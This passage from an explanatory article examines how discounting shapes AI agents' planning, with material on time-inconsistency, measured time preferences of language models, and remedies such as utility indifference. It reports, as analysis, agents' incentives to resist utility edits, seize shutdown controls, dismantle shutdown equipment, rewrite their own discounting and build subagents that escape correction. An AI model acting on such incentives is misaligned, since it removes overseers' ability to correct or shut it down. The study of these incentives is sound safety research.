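| 3 | 0.800 | 0.583 | 0.001 |

With γ = 0.9, the agent stops at step 2 and receives 0.75. With γ = 0.1, it stops immediately and receives 0.5. The agent with γ = 0.1 gives the next step only a tenth of the weight that the agent with the two-step window gives it, but still receives more than that agent because it carries out its plan.

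Replacing the window with a fixed end date removes the problem. If an agent gives full weight to every reward up to step 9 and none afterwards, it plans to stop at step 9 for a reward of 10/11, or about 0.91, and it follows that plan. Its weights are tied to fixed dates, so they don't change as the agent gets older. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the end date in advance.

The oracle with a deadline and Cohen and colleagues' boxed agent both have fixed end dates, so they are time-consistent until those dates arrive. But if operators kept extending an oracle's deadline before it arrived, the deadline would become a sliding window, and the oracle might keep postponing its answer.

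Many game-playing programs use a sliding window, since they search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble, presumably because few strategic games reward postponement in this way.

### What can an agent do if it foresees its reversals?

At every step, the agent with the two-step window expects to stop at the next one, but it never does. Economists call such an agent naive. They call an agent sophisticated if it predicts its own reversals. A sophisticated agent may try to prevent its later self from changing the plan.

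The agent with κ = 0.2 per day could bind itself at the start to wait for the 110 dollars, and it would pay up to 99 cents to do so. On day 30 it would pay up to 8.33 dollars to get out of the arrangement and take the 100 dollars, so the arrangement works only if escaping from it costs more than that.

Yudkowsky considered such conflicts a strong objection to all non-exponential discounts. He wrote that these discounts force an agent to wage war against its future selves. In his example, an agent in 2008 pays a dollar to get option A in 2011 rather than option B in 2010. In 2009 it pays another dollar to switch back to B.

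One reply is that an agent's earlier and later selves can have different goals without fighting, just as two people can. They could strike a bargain, or the earlier self could make a commitment that a third party enforces. The earlier self also has no reason to pay the dollar in Yudkowsky's example, because it can predict that its later self will switch back.

A bargain isn't always possible. To persuade its later self to wait for the 110 dollars, the earlier self would have to set aside 8.33 dollars, payable on day 30 if the later self waits. Valued at the start, that payment would cost the earlier self 1.19 dollars, more than the 99 cents it would gain from the wait. If the later prize were 115 dollars, a payment of 4.17 dollars would be enough. That would cost the earlier self about 60 cents, and it would gain 1.69 dollars from the wait.

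An AI system might have the simpler option of rewriting its own discounting. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* gives the example of an agent with weights of 1 for the present, 0.1 for the next step and 0.09 for the step after that. It prefers 5 units of utility in two steps, worth 0.45, to 1 unit in one step, worth 0.1. A step later it would prefer the 1 unit, then worth 1, to the 5 units, then worth 0.5. The agent therefore has a reason to change its discounting before then, and would give up up to 0.35 units now to do it. An exponential agent has no such reason, so it would keep the discount its designers gave it.

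The rewritten agent could be far more patient than its designers intended. Judged by the agent's current weights, the best successor keeps the weight that each date has now. In the example, when the first step arrived, that successor would value the second step at 90 per cent of the first, while the original agent would value it at 10 per cent. If an agent with κ = 9 per second fixed its weights in this way when it started, its half-life would be about an hour after running for an hour, and about a year after running for a year.

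An agent that can't commit itself to future choices or rewrite itself can still treat its later selves' choices as fixed and plan around them. Lattimore and Hutter model this as a game with one player for each time step. Each player ranks outcomes using the discount weights that apply at its own step.

In one of their examples, the first player can take a reward of 4 immediately or continue. If it continues, it gets 1, and the second player chooses between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. The first player weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, so it values the immediate 4 at 8, the sequence 1, 3 at 5, and the sequence 1, 1, 3 at 9. It would prefer the last sequence. But the second player weights the last two steps by 3 and 1, so it values the immediate 3 at 9 and 1 followed by 3 at 6. The first player foresees that the second will take the 3, which makes continuing worth only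 5 to the first player, so it takes the 4.

A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every possible history, no single player would gain by departing from it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such equilibrium exists for any discount under which the value of distant rewards shrinks to zero, even with infinitely many steps.

The agent with the two-step window does stop if it can predict what its later selves will do. Suppose its selves stop at every second step. A self that is due to stop will do so, because if it went on, the next self would go on too, and the reward would come outside the first one's window. The self before it waits, because stopping now brings less than the next self will collect. There are two such equilibria, one that earns 1/2 at step 0 and one that earns 2/3 at step 1. The first self can choose between them and prefers the 2/3.

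In other games, the equilibria can also differ in value, and it may be unclear which one the selves will follow. The agent must also know exactly how its weights will change. Lattimore and Hutter count the unclear choice among equilibria as another reason to give agents time-consistent discounts from the start.

### An experiment with three kinds of discount

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests different discount functions on a simulated agent. The agent, AIμ, is a variant of AIXI that already knows how its environment works, so mistaken beliefs about the environment could not explain any odd behaviour. It planned by sampling possible futures, usually up to ten steps ahead.

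At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000. The larger reward required six steps of work in a row, with no reward until the last. Over 200 steps, an agent that always took the small reward earned 792, and one that always worked for the large reward earned 33,000. The researchers looked for reversals by comparing each action with the plan the agent had made one step earlier.

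With exponential discounting, the agent never departed from its previous plan. It always took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less and worked for the large one when γ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it switched between the two, which the paper attributes to errors in the agent's search. When the discount weights fell as a power of the agent's age, it took small rewards for about 100 steps, then gradually moved to the large one. It earned 15,412 in reward and showed no reversals.

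Lamont and colleagues tested hyperbolic discounting with values of κ from 1 to 3. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then work for the large one. All 200 of its actions broke the plan from the step before, and it never collected the large reward. They describe the agent as "eternally procrastinating". They found no such reversals at the other values.

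The experiment shows that a running program can postpone in this way, but the reported values of κ are hard to interpret. The agent took small rewards when κ was below 1.8 and worked for the large one when κ was above 1.8, but under the researchers' own formula, a higher κ should make an agent less patient. The formula also implies that even at κ = 3, the large reward six steps away is worth more than 50, while six small rewards are worth less than 7. The program may have used κ differently from the formula. The test for reversals could also miss a departure from a plan made more than one step earlier.

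### How do language models choose between sooner and later?

Researchers can try to infer a language model's discount curve from its choices between earlier and later outcomes, even though nobody sets one. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different amount, from $500 to $30,000, after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later amount at which a model would be equally likely to choose either option. For example, if a model treats $2,000 in two years as equal to $1,000 now, its weight for a two-year delay is 0.5.

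GPT-4o's discount weights closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale while the exponential fit got worse. *Utility Engineering* concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape alone doesn't establish this, because a hyperbolic curve with a high κ can fall very steeply over five years. The main analysis also left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so the result applies only to models whose answers did.

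Findings differ on whether language models are more or less patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used amounts up to 1,000 dollars and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. It assumed a hyperbolic curve, so its results don't help settle what shape the models' discount curves take.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, got the opposite result from a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They then varied the later sum in each choice, up to 20 times the immediate one, and searched for the point where the model's answer flipped. The table gives the estimated hyperbolic rate per day, which the paper calls k. A reward loses half its value after 1/k days.

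| Who answered | Method | Rate k per day | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without a drug addiction | questionnaire | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Heroin patients | questionnaire | 0.025 | 40 days |
| Qwen3-4B | questionnaire | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B | questionnaire | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Claude and Gemini | questionnaire | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-4B | search for flip points, median | 0.018 | 56 days |
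| Qwen3-8B | search for flip points, median | 0.057 | 18 days |

Qwen3-4B is about five times as patient as people when measured by the questionnaire, but slightly less patient than people when measured by the search. The search also found no flip point for 19 of the 27 choices with Qwen3-8B. The steepest discount rate in the experiment was 1.25 per day, from Qwen3-4B when it was told to play a heroin patient. Even at that rate, a reward takes 19 hours to lose half its value.

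The models' explanations give more reason for doubt. When Qwen3-4B had to reason before it answered, it chose 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week. Playing a heroin patient, it chose 47 dollars today over 924 dollars in 160 days, but switched when the later sum rose to 925. It gave nearly the same reasons both times, all for taking the money today. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for 54 dollars it could have had at once, and described this as practice in impulse control.

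*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability. The study gave 12 models a list of choices between small sums at different dates and asked where they would switch to the later payment. The answers implied discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95. When the models were told to be future-oriented or present-oriented, only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, both reasoning models, shifted their answers by close to the full range. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future, and its answers to the same question varied widely. In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve, though those choices involved larger sums and longer delays.

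A model with a steady preference should at least be more willing to wait when the premium for waiting rises and less willing when the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) estimated how the probability of choosing the later reward depended on both. Most of the models, including several that reason before they answer, did not show this pattern.

Newer and larger models do better on a simpler test of coherence. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models 20,000 dollars in six months or at least 100,000 dollars in ten years, and some prompts stated a time horizon for the decision. With a horizon of one to five years, only the smaller sum arrives in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the larger sum in about half of these cases, mostly by picking whichever option came first. With a two-year horizon, it changed its answer every time the researchers swapped the order of the options. Models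 such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family chose correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. These models can therefore take a deadline into account, but we can infer little from this test about how much they discount.

There is some evidence that a model's time preference is present in its internal activity as well as in the wording of its answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced the Qwen model's choice between short-term and long-term options to a group of its middle and upper layers. When they added a chosen pattern to the activity in one of these layers, the odds that the model favoured a long-term answer over a short-term one rose about 3.4-fold. Stronger interventions made the model's writing worse.

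A further difficulty is that models' training data includes descriptions of these experiments. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may recognise a textbook problem and give the solution it has learned. The researchers also measured patience less directly, with a simulated job search in which a model accepts or rejects offers. A patient job-seeker turns down more offers because it gives more weight to better pay later. The researchers could infer discount factors from these decisions, but the preferences were more fragile than in simple games about dividing money, and harder to explain as rational choices.

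Asking a model about hypothetical dollars also doesn't show whether it would reverse its plans. A hyperbolic curve describes how the model compares delays when it answers. The model would reverse a choice later only if it applied the same curve again as the dates approached. To test this, researchers would have to offer it the same choice repeatedly while the delay shrank. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) comes closer to this than a questionnaire does. It adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiments, in which children could have a treat immediately or wait for a better one, and measures how many minutes a model waits.

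## How can the side effects be reduced, and what does each remedy cost?

Stuart Armstrong, who worked out when a discounting agent would start looking for a way into the past, also proposed a remedy for that one side effect. In *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, he suggests editing the agent's utility function while the agent runs, either at regular intervals or continuously. The edit puts much smaller values on everything before the present moment and leaves the weights on the future unchanged.

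The simplest new weight for the past is zero. Armstrong also mentions making the weights fall towards the past as they do towards the future, so that the present is always the most important time. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a reward 50 years ago would then have a weight of 0.005 instead of 194. An agent that earns a reward of 1 a year values its future work at 10, and a trip into the past could raise that to at most 19. The agent would search for a way to travel back only if it put the chance of success above 53 per cent.

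A steep discount requires frequent edits. Between edits, the most valuable date the agent could return to is the moment of the last edit. With a rate of 10 per cent a year and an edit every year, a reward at that moment has at most 1.11 times the weight of a reward now. With a rate of 90 per cent per second and an edit every minute, it can have 10⁶⁰ times the weight. At that rate, the edits would have to come at least every three seconds to deter a search that has a 0.1 per cent chance of success.

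### Why the agent needs compensation

An agent that judges the edit by its present utility function has a reason to prevent it, because the edited agent will neglect dates that matter under that function. Armstrong proposes compensating the agent with as much utility as it would lose through the edit. He calls this applying corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have incentives to resist.

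The compensation method comes from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). In the paper's example, a person is ready to set off explosives that would destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI would take control of the explosives or the person before defecting. Armstrong wanted an AI that was indifferent to whether the explosives went off, so he made the explosion depend on a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always allows it.

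Consider all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Suppose their average utility is 5 if the explosives go off and 100 if they don't. The designers add 95 to the utility of every world with an explosion. Both averages are now 100, and the AI gains nothing by changing the odds. In general, each world in which X happens gets

new utility = old utility − average if X happens + average if X doesn't happen

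The designers can do this without understanding the utility function, and they don't have to give the AI any false beliefs about the detonator.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, adapts the method to an agent whose utility function changes from u to v. At the change, the agent's utility becomes

v − (expected v if the change goes through) + (expected u if the change fails)

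plus any constants left over from earlier changes. He proves that the agent pursues only u before the change and only v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking the change or bringing it about. The construction extends to a whole sequence of utility functions, as a continual correction requires. It assumes that the agent can produce only a limited amount of utility, and that every change has a tiny chance of failing permanently. Without that chance, the "expected u if the change fails" would have no meaning.

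### A worked case

Suppose an agent discounts at 10 per cent a year, has run for 50 years and receives a reward of 1 a year. It could instead put all its effort into looking for a way back to the time it started, with a 1 per cent chance of success. Working from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Under the old utility function, the same work done from the start is worth 10 ÷ 0.9^50, or about 1,940, so the search is worth about 19.4, which is more than continuing to work.

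| Utility function | Keep working | Search for a way back |
|---|---|---|
| Old, with full weights on the past | 10 | 19.4 |
| New, with no weight on the past | 10 | 0 |

After the edit, the agent will keep working. Judged by the old function, that is a loss of 9.4, and the agent would give up as much as 9.4 years' reward, paid now, to block the edit. The compensation is therefore 19.4 − 10 = 9.4. An edited agent that works gets 10 + 9.4 = 19.4, exactly what it expected from refusing the edit, so it has no reason to resist. The 9.4 is a constant once the agent has received it, and the agent's later choices depend only on the new function. (The agent also loses the weight on rewards it has already earned. The compensation has to cover that too, but the amount doesn't depend on what the agent does next.)

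*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows how such a payment changes behaviour before the switch. In its example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later sells drinks to anyone with a wristband. A human checks 1 per cent of the wristbands and penalises mistakes. If the robot adds up its rewards from both jobs, it expects about 0.5 per visitor from giving wristbands honestly and 0.99 from giving them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody. A compensating payment between the two jobs cancels whatever the robot would gain in drink sales from extra wristbands. The robot then gives wristbands only to visitors who look old enough, and still serves everyone who has one.

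### Where compensation can fail

An indifferent agent has no reason to keep the machinery that edits it. Armstrong notes that such an agent might dismantle its own shutdown equipment if it needed the raw materials. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an agent that deleted the compensating reward would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new function. In the worked case, subtracting 99 per cent of 10 instead of all of it brings the edited agent's total to 19.5, a gain of 0.1 from the edit. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.1 in reward to make the edit happen, so it is no longer quite indifferent.

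The compensating reward must also be the right size. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which an agent that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected on reaching the point where people can press the button. The agent may still gain by never reaching that point. In one example, it lets people shut it down only because avoiding that point would reduce its reward. The paper suggests basing the compensation on the reward the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

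Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein raise a deeper objection, reported on a reference page also called *Utility indifference*. The payment subtracts the value of the new utility function, and they regard a negated utility function as a warning sign in any design. In the worked case, if the agent could make its future under the new function look worth 2 instead of 10 at the moment of the edit, it would receive a payment of 17.4 instead of 9.4, and could then go back to earning 10.

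Indifference also makes an agent wasteful. Armstrong points out that the agent will sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. This waste almost disappears when the edits change only how the agent values past rewards, because the old and new functions rank all future rewards in the same order. For example, an agent with a discount of 10 per cent a year makes the same investments with or without the correction.

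### Subagents and a cap on utility

Armstrong raises an objection to his own correction. The edits apply to the agent but not to what it builds, so the agent could build a subagent, another AI that works on its behalf. The subagent would research time travel for as long as necessary, then return to the present with extra resources, which would raise the agent's utility at the moment it made the decision.

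Suppose the agent must give up a reward of c now to launch the subagent, which has a probability p of returning with resources worth G. The agent launches it if pG is greater than c. The discount rate doesn't affect this decision, because the subagent arrives now however long it spent on its research. If p is 0.1 per cent and G is a million, launching the subagent is worth 1,000 to the agent on its first day. So even an agent that discounts at 90 per cent per second, and would refuse to wait half a minute for almost any reward, would launch a subagent that spends a thousand years on research.

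To limit this, Armstrong proposes capping the agent's utility at any given moment. If the agent already gets 1 and the cap is 2, the subagent can add at most 1, and launching it is worth 0.001 instead of 1,000. The agent would still launch the subagent if that meant giving up less than 0.001 in utility. The cap also removes the agent's reason to pursue legitimate windfalls, so Armstrong would raise it over time. But if the cap rises faster than the discount shrinks later rewards, the discounted sum may become infinite, and the agent would do best to postpone its work.

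Armstrong promised a more specific treatment of subagents, but later posts describe the problem more than they solve it. *The subagent problem is really hard* observes that switching off an AI achieves little once its subagents are doing its work. According to *Tackling the subagent problem preliminary analysis*, a designer who forbids subagents has to define them, and if the definition is flawed, the AI could build something that falls just outside it. A partial reply is that the easiest subagent to make is an exact copy, which would carry the same correction. To make a subagent without the correction, the agent would probably have to train a new system, which it might then struggle to control. Soares and colleagues, who also wanted shutdown behaviour to carry over to new subsystems, concluded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements.

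### Forward-only weights from the start

A designer could avoid the edits by using discount weights that count only from the present onward. This is clearly better for an agent that measures time in its own steps, like Lattimore and Hutter's, because there is nothing to compensate for and no mechanism that could be lost.

The two designs lead to different behaviour if an agent cares about dates in the world and thinks it might reach earlier ones. Suppose it discounts at 10 per cent a year and puts the chance of finding a way back at 0.1 per cent. On its first day, it wants its later self to search for one after a century, but knows that self will ignore the past and refuse. By arranging the search in advance, for example with a program that starts in a hundred years, it could gain almost 0.1 per cent of the value of all its work.

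Compensation removes much of this motive. Armstrong proves that an indifferent agent plans as if its utility function will never change. If it can raise u now or raise it more after the change, it puts the action off and then never takes it. An agent under continual correction can therefore expect to search for time travel in a century, yet make no preparations and never search. However, its subagents could still search while the agent goes on working.

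Neither design helps with delayed harm, and the agent gains as much as before by stopping a clock that its utility function reads.

### A fixed lifetime

A designer can replace a constant discount rate instead of repairing it. The simplest substitute gives every reward full weight up to step m and none afterwards. This makes the agent time-consistent, and if no reward exceeds R, the total can't exceed mR. However, the designer must choose the agent's lifetime, m, in advance. Lattimore and Hutter also mention that mathematicians can't study the agent's long-run performance, because rewards after step m don't count.

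Giving an agent a short lifetime keeps its plans short. For example, an oracle with a one-hour lifetime weighs a harm in 50 minutes the same as a harm now, but it still ignores any harm after the hour ends.

The agent still has a motive for time travel, but a weaker one. If it earns 1 per step over a life of m steps, its remaining work at step k is worth about m − k, while a search that returns it to the start with probability p is worth pm. It therefore prefers the search once less than a fraction p of its life remains. If p is 0.1 per cent, that is the last 3.6 seconds of a one-hour life or the last year of a thousand-year life, which leaves little time to search. A designer can remove the remaining motive by giving past steps no weight.

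### Weights that let the horizon grow

Hutter favours a discount under which the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. His 2006 paper compares five kinds of weights. In the table below, k is the agent's age in steps, and the effective horizon is the delay beyond which half of the remaining weight lies. The last column shows the results of his formulas for an agent aged 1,000 steps, with m = 10,000, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5.

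| Discount | Weight at step k | Total weight from step k on | Effective horizon | Quasi-horizon | Effective horizon at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | (m − k + 1)/2 | m − k + 1 | 4,500 |
| Geometric | γᵏ | γᵏ/(1−γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 1/(1−γ) | 69 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | k | k + 1 | 1,000 |
| Power | 1/k^(1+ε) | about 1/(εk^ε) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | about k/ε | 3,000 |
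| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about 1/ln k | about k² | about k ln k | 1,000,000 |

Under quadratic discounting, which Hutter recommends, the effective horizon equals the agent's age. He remarks that people seem to plan similarly, since a person aged k years rarely plans more than k years ahead. The weights have a finite sum, and the agent is time-consistent because each weight belongs to a fixed age. The agent can also solve some problems that an agent with a constant γ cannot. A geometric discounter may keep playing an inferior slot machine forever, but an agent whose horizon keeps growing eventually finds it worthwhile to try the others.

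Hutter also argues that these weights introduce no artificial time scale, which is true for an old agent but not for a young one. The first step alone carries half of the total weight, so a young agent's choices still depend on how long a step is. In Hutter's waiting problem, an agent can collect a single reward, worth (k−1)/k if taken at step k. A quadratic discounter takes 0.5 at step 2, long before its horizon has grown.

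An older agent of this kind gives much more weight to delayed harm. At age 30, it gives a harm a century away a weight of about (30/130)², or 0.05, compared with 0.00003 at a constant discount rate of 10 per cent a year. It also gives more weight to the distant rewards of long plans. A quadratic discounter of age k will wait up to about k(√G − 1) for a prize G times as large as an immediate one. For the paperclip maker's takeover, G is 6 × 10²⁶, so an agent one second old would wait up to about 780,000 years. A short effective horizon does little to deter an agent from such plans if its weights fall slowly beyond that horizon.

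Quadratic weights also fail to keep the sum finite if rewards grow by a constant percentage, however small, because exponential growth eventually outgrows any power of time. The weights fall with age, so the start of the agent's life again becomes the most valuable time. If the chance of success is 0.1 per cent, searching for a way back to the start is worth more than ordinary work after 1,000 steps. Armstrong's edits would remove the motive to search here too, because they don't change the future weights.

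Most universal agents still use a constant γ. Kim and Lee note that under some other discounts, the sum their agent predicts can take infinitely many values, which would complicate the proofs and the program. They therefore round the sum to one of a fixed number of levels.

### Average reward

An agent that maximises its long-run average reward needs no discount weights, but it may put off good behaviour forever. Hutter (2006) examines how far this average differs from a discounted value.

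He compares the average reward up to step m, as m grows, with the discounted value of rewards from step k onward, as k grows. He divides the discounted value by the total remaining weight so that both quantities lie between 0 and 1. His main theorem is that if both have limits, the limits are equal. This holds for any sequence of bounded rewards and any discount weights that never increase from one step to the next and have a finite sum.

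Either can also fail to converge. The table shows three reward patterns. Hutter works through most of the entries, and the rest follow from his theorems and formulas.

| Rewards | Long-run average | Geometric, γ = 0.9 | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | alternates between 0.53 and 0.47 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, … | 1/2 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
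| One 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

A geometric discounter has a fixed effective horizon, so its value jumps whenever a long run of rewards of 1 or 0 fills that horizon. If the horizon instead grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, it covers enough runs to average them out, and the discounted value converges whenever the long-run average reward does. The converse holds if the horizon grows no faster than in proportion to age. Under power discounting, the horizon grows in proportion to age, so either both limits exist or neither does.

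The theorem compares two ways of scoring the same sequence of rewards in the distant future, so agents that use them can still choose differently today. The quadratic discounter collects its reward of 0.5 at step 2, while the average-reward agent never has a reason to collect.

Using average reward removes the preference for early dates, and with it this motive for time travel and for setting back a clock. The agent gives full weight to permanent harm but none to temporary harm, even if it lasts a million years, because the average recovers. The agent will also wait any length of time for a lasting improvement. Turner and colleagues proved their main result on avoiding shutdown for average-reward agents.

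### Environments with a finite total

Lattimore and Hutter credit Shane Legg and Hutter with the idea of dropping the discount and restricting the environments instead. Every reward gets a weight of 1, and the theory covers only environments in which the total reward stays finite. Lattimore and Hutter require the expected future reward under any policy to shrink to zero as time passes. This rules out an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but allows one that gives the same reward with a 1 per cent chance of ending after each step, where the expected total is 100.

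A commenter on *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* similarly thinks designers should avoid discounting and get its effects from facts about the future, such as expected wealth. The commenter would use Armstrong's correction only for designs that need a discount as a practical tool.

This approach gives delayed harm its full weight as long as the agent's world is likely to last. But it assumes that the total reward is finite. If the real environment can provide a steady reward forever, the designer must either exclude that environment or scale down later rewards. Multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ would work, but this reintroduces the discount and its side effects. If the total stays finite for some other reason, the agent will wait as long as necessary for a larger reward, provided it expects to survive.

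### The remedies compared

The table measures how well each design prevents long plans, using the example of the paperclip maker's takeover, whose reward is 6 × 10²⁶ times as large as what the agent could have immediately. This measure assumes that rewards have an upper limit.

| Design | Is the sum finite? | Longest delay accepted for the takeover | Side effect it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
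| Constant 90 per cent per second | yes | 27 seconds | none | neglects later harm; may seek its own past |
| The same, with Armstrong's correction | yes | 27 seconds | the agent's own search for the past | subagents; machinery the agent has no reason to keep |
| The same, with forward-only weights | yes | 27 seconds | the agent's own search for the past | may arrange a search in advance, if it values dates in the world |
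| Fixed lifetime of one hour | yes | until the hour ends | neglect of harm within the hour | ignores everything later; may stop its clock |
| Quadratic weights, at the age of one hour | yes | 2.8 billion years | neglect of later harm, more so with age | no finite sum if rewards grow by a fixed percentage |
| Average reward | always bounded, but may not settle | no limit, if the gain lasts | preference for early dates; neglect of permanent harm | may postpone forever; ignores temporary harm |
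| Only environments with a finite total | yes, by assumption | no limit, if the agent expects to survive | neglect of later harm | excludes steady rewards without end |

A designer who only wants a finite sum can use most of these rows, but only the first four prevent long plans, and all four neglect harm beyond a short horizon. No other discount curve would avoid this, because any curve gives a harm and a prize next week the same weight. A weight high enough for the agent to avoid causing a disaster next week is also high enough for it to work towards an equally large prize. To make an agent avoid later harm without pursuing later prizes, a designer needs something other than a discount, such as an overseer's approval in MONA.
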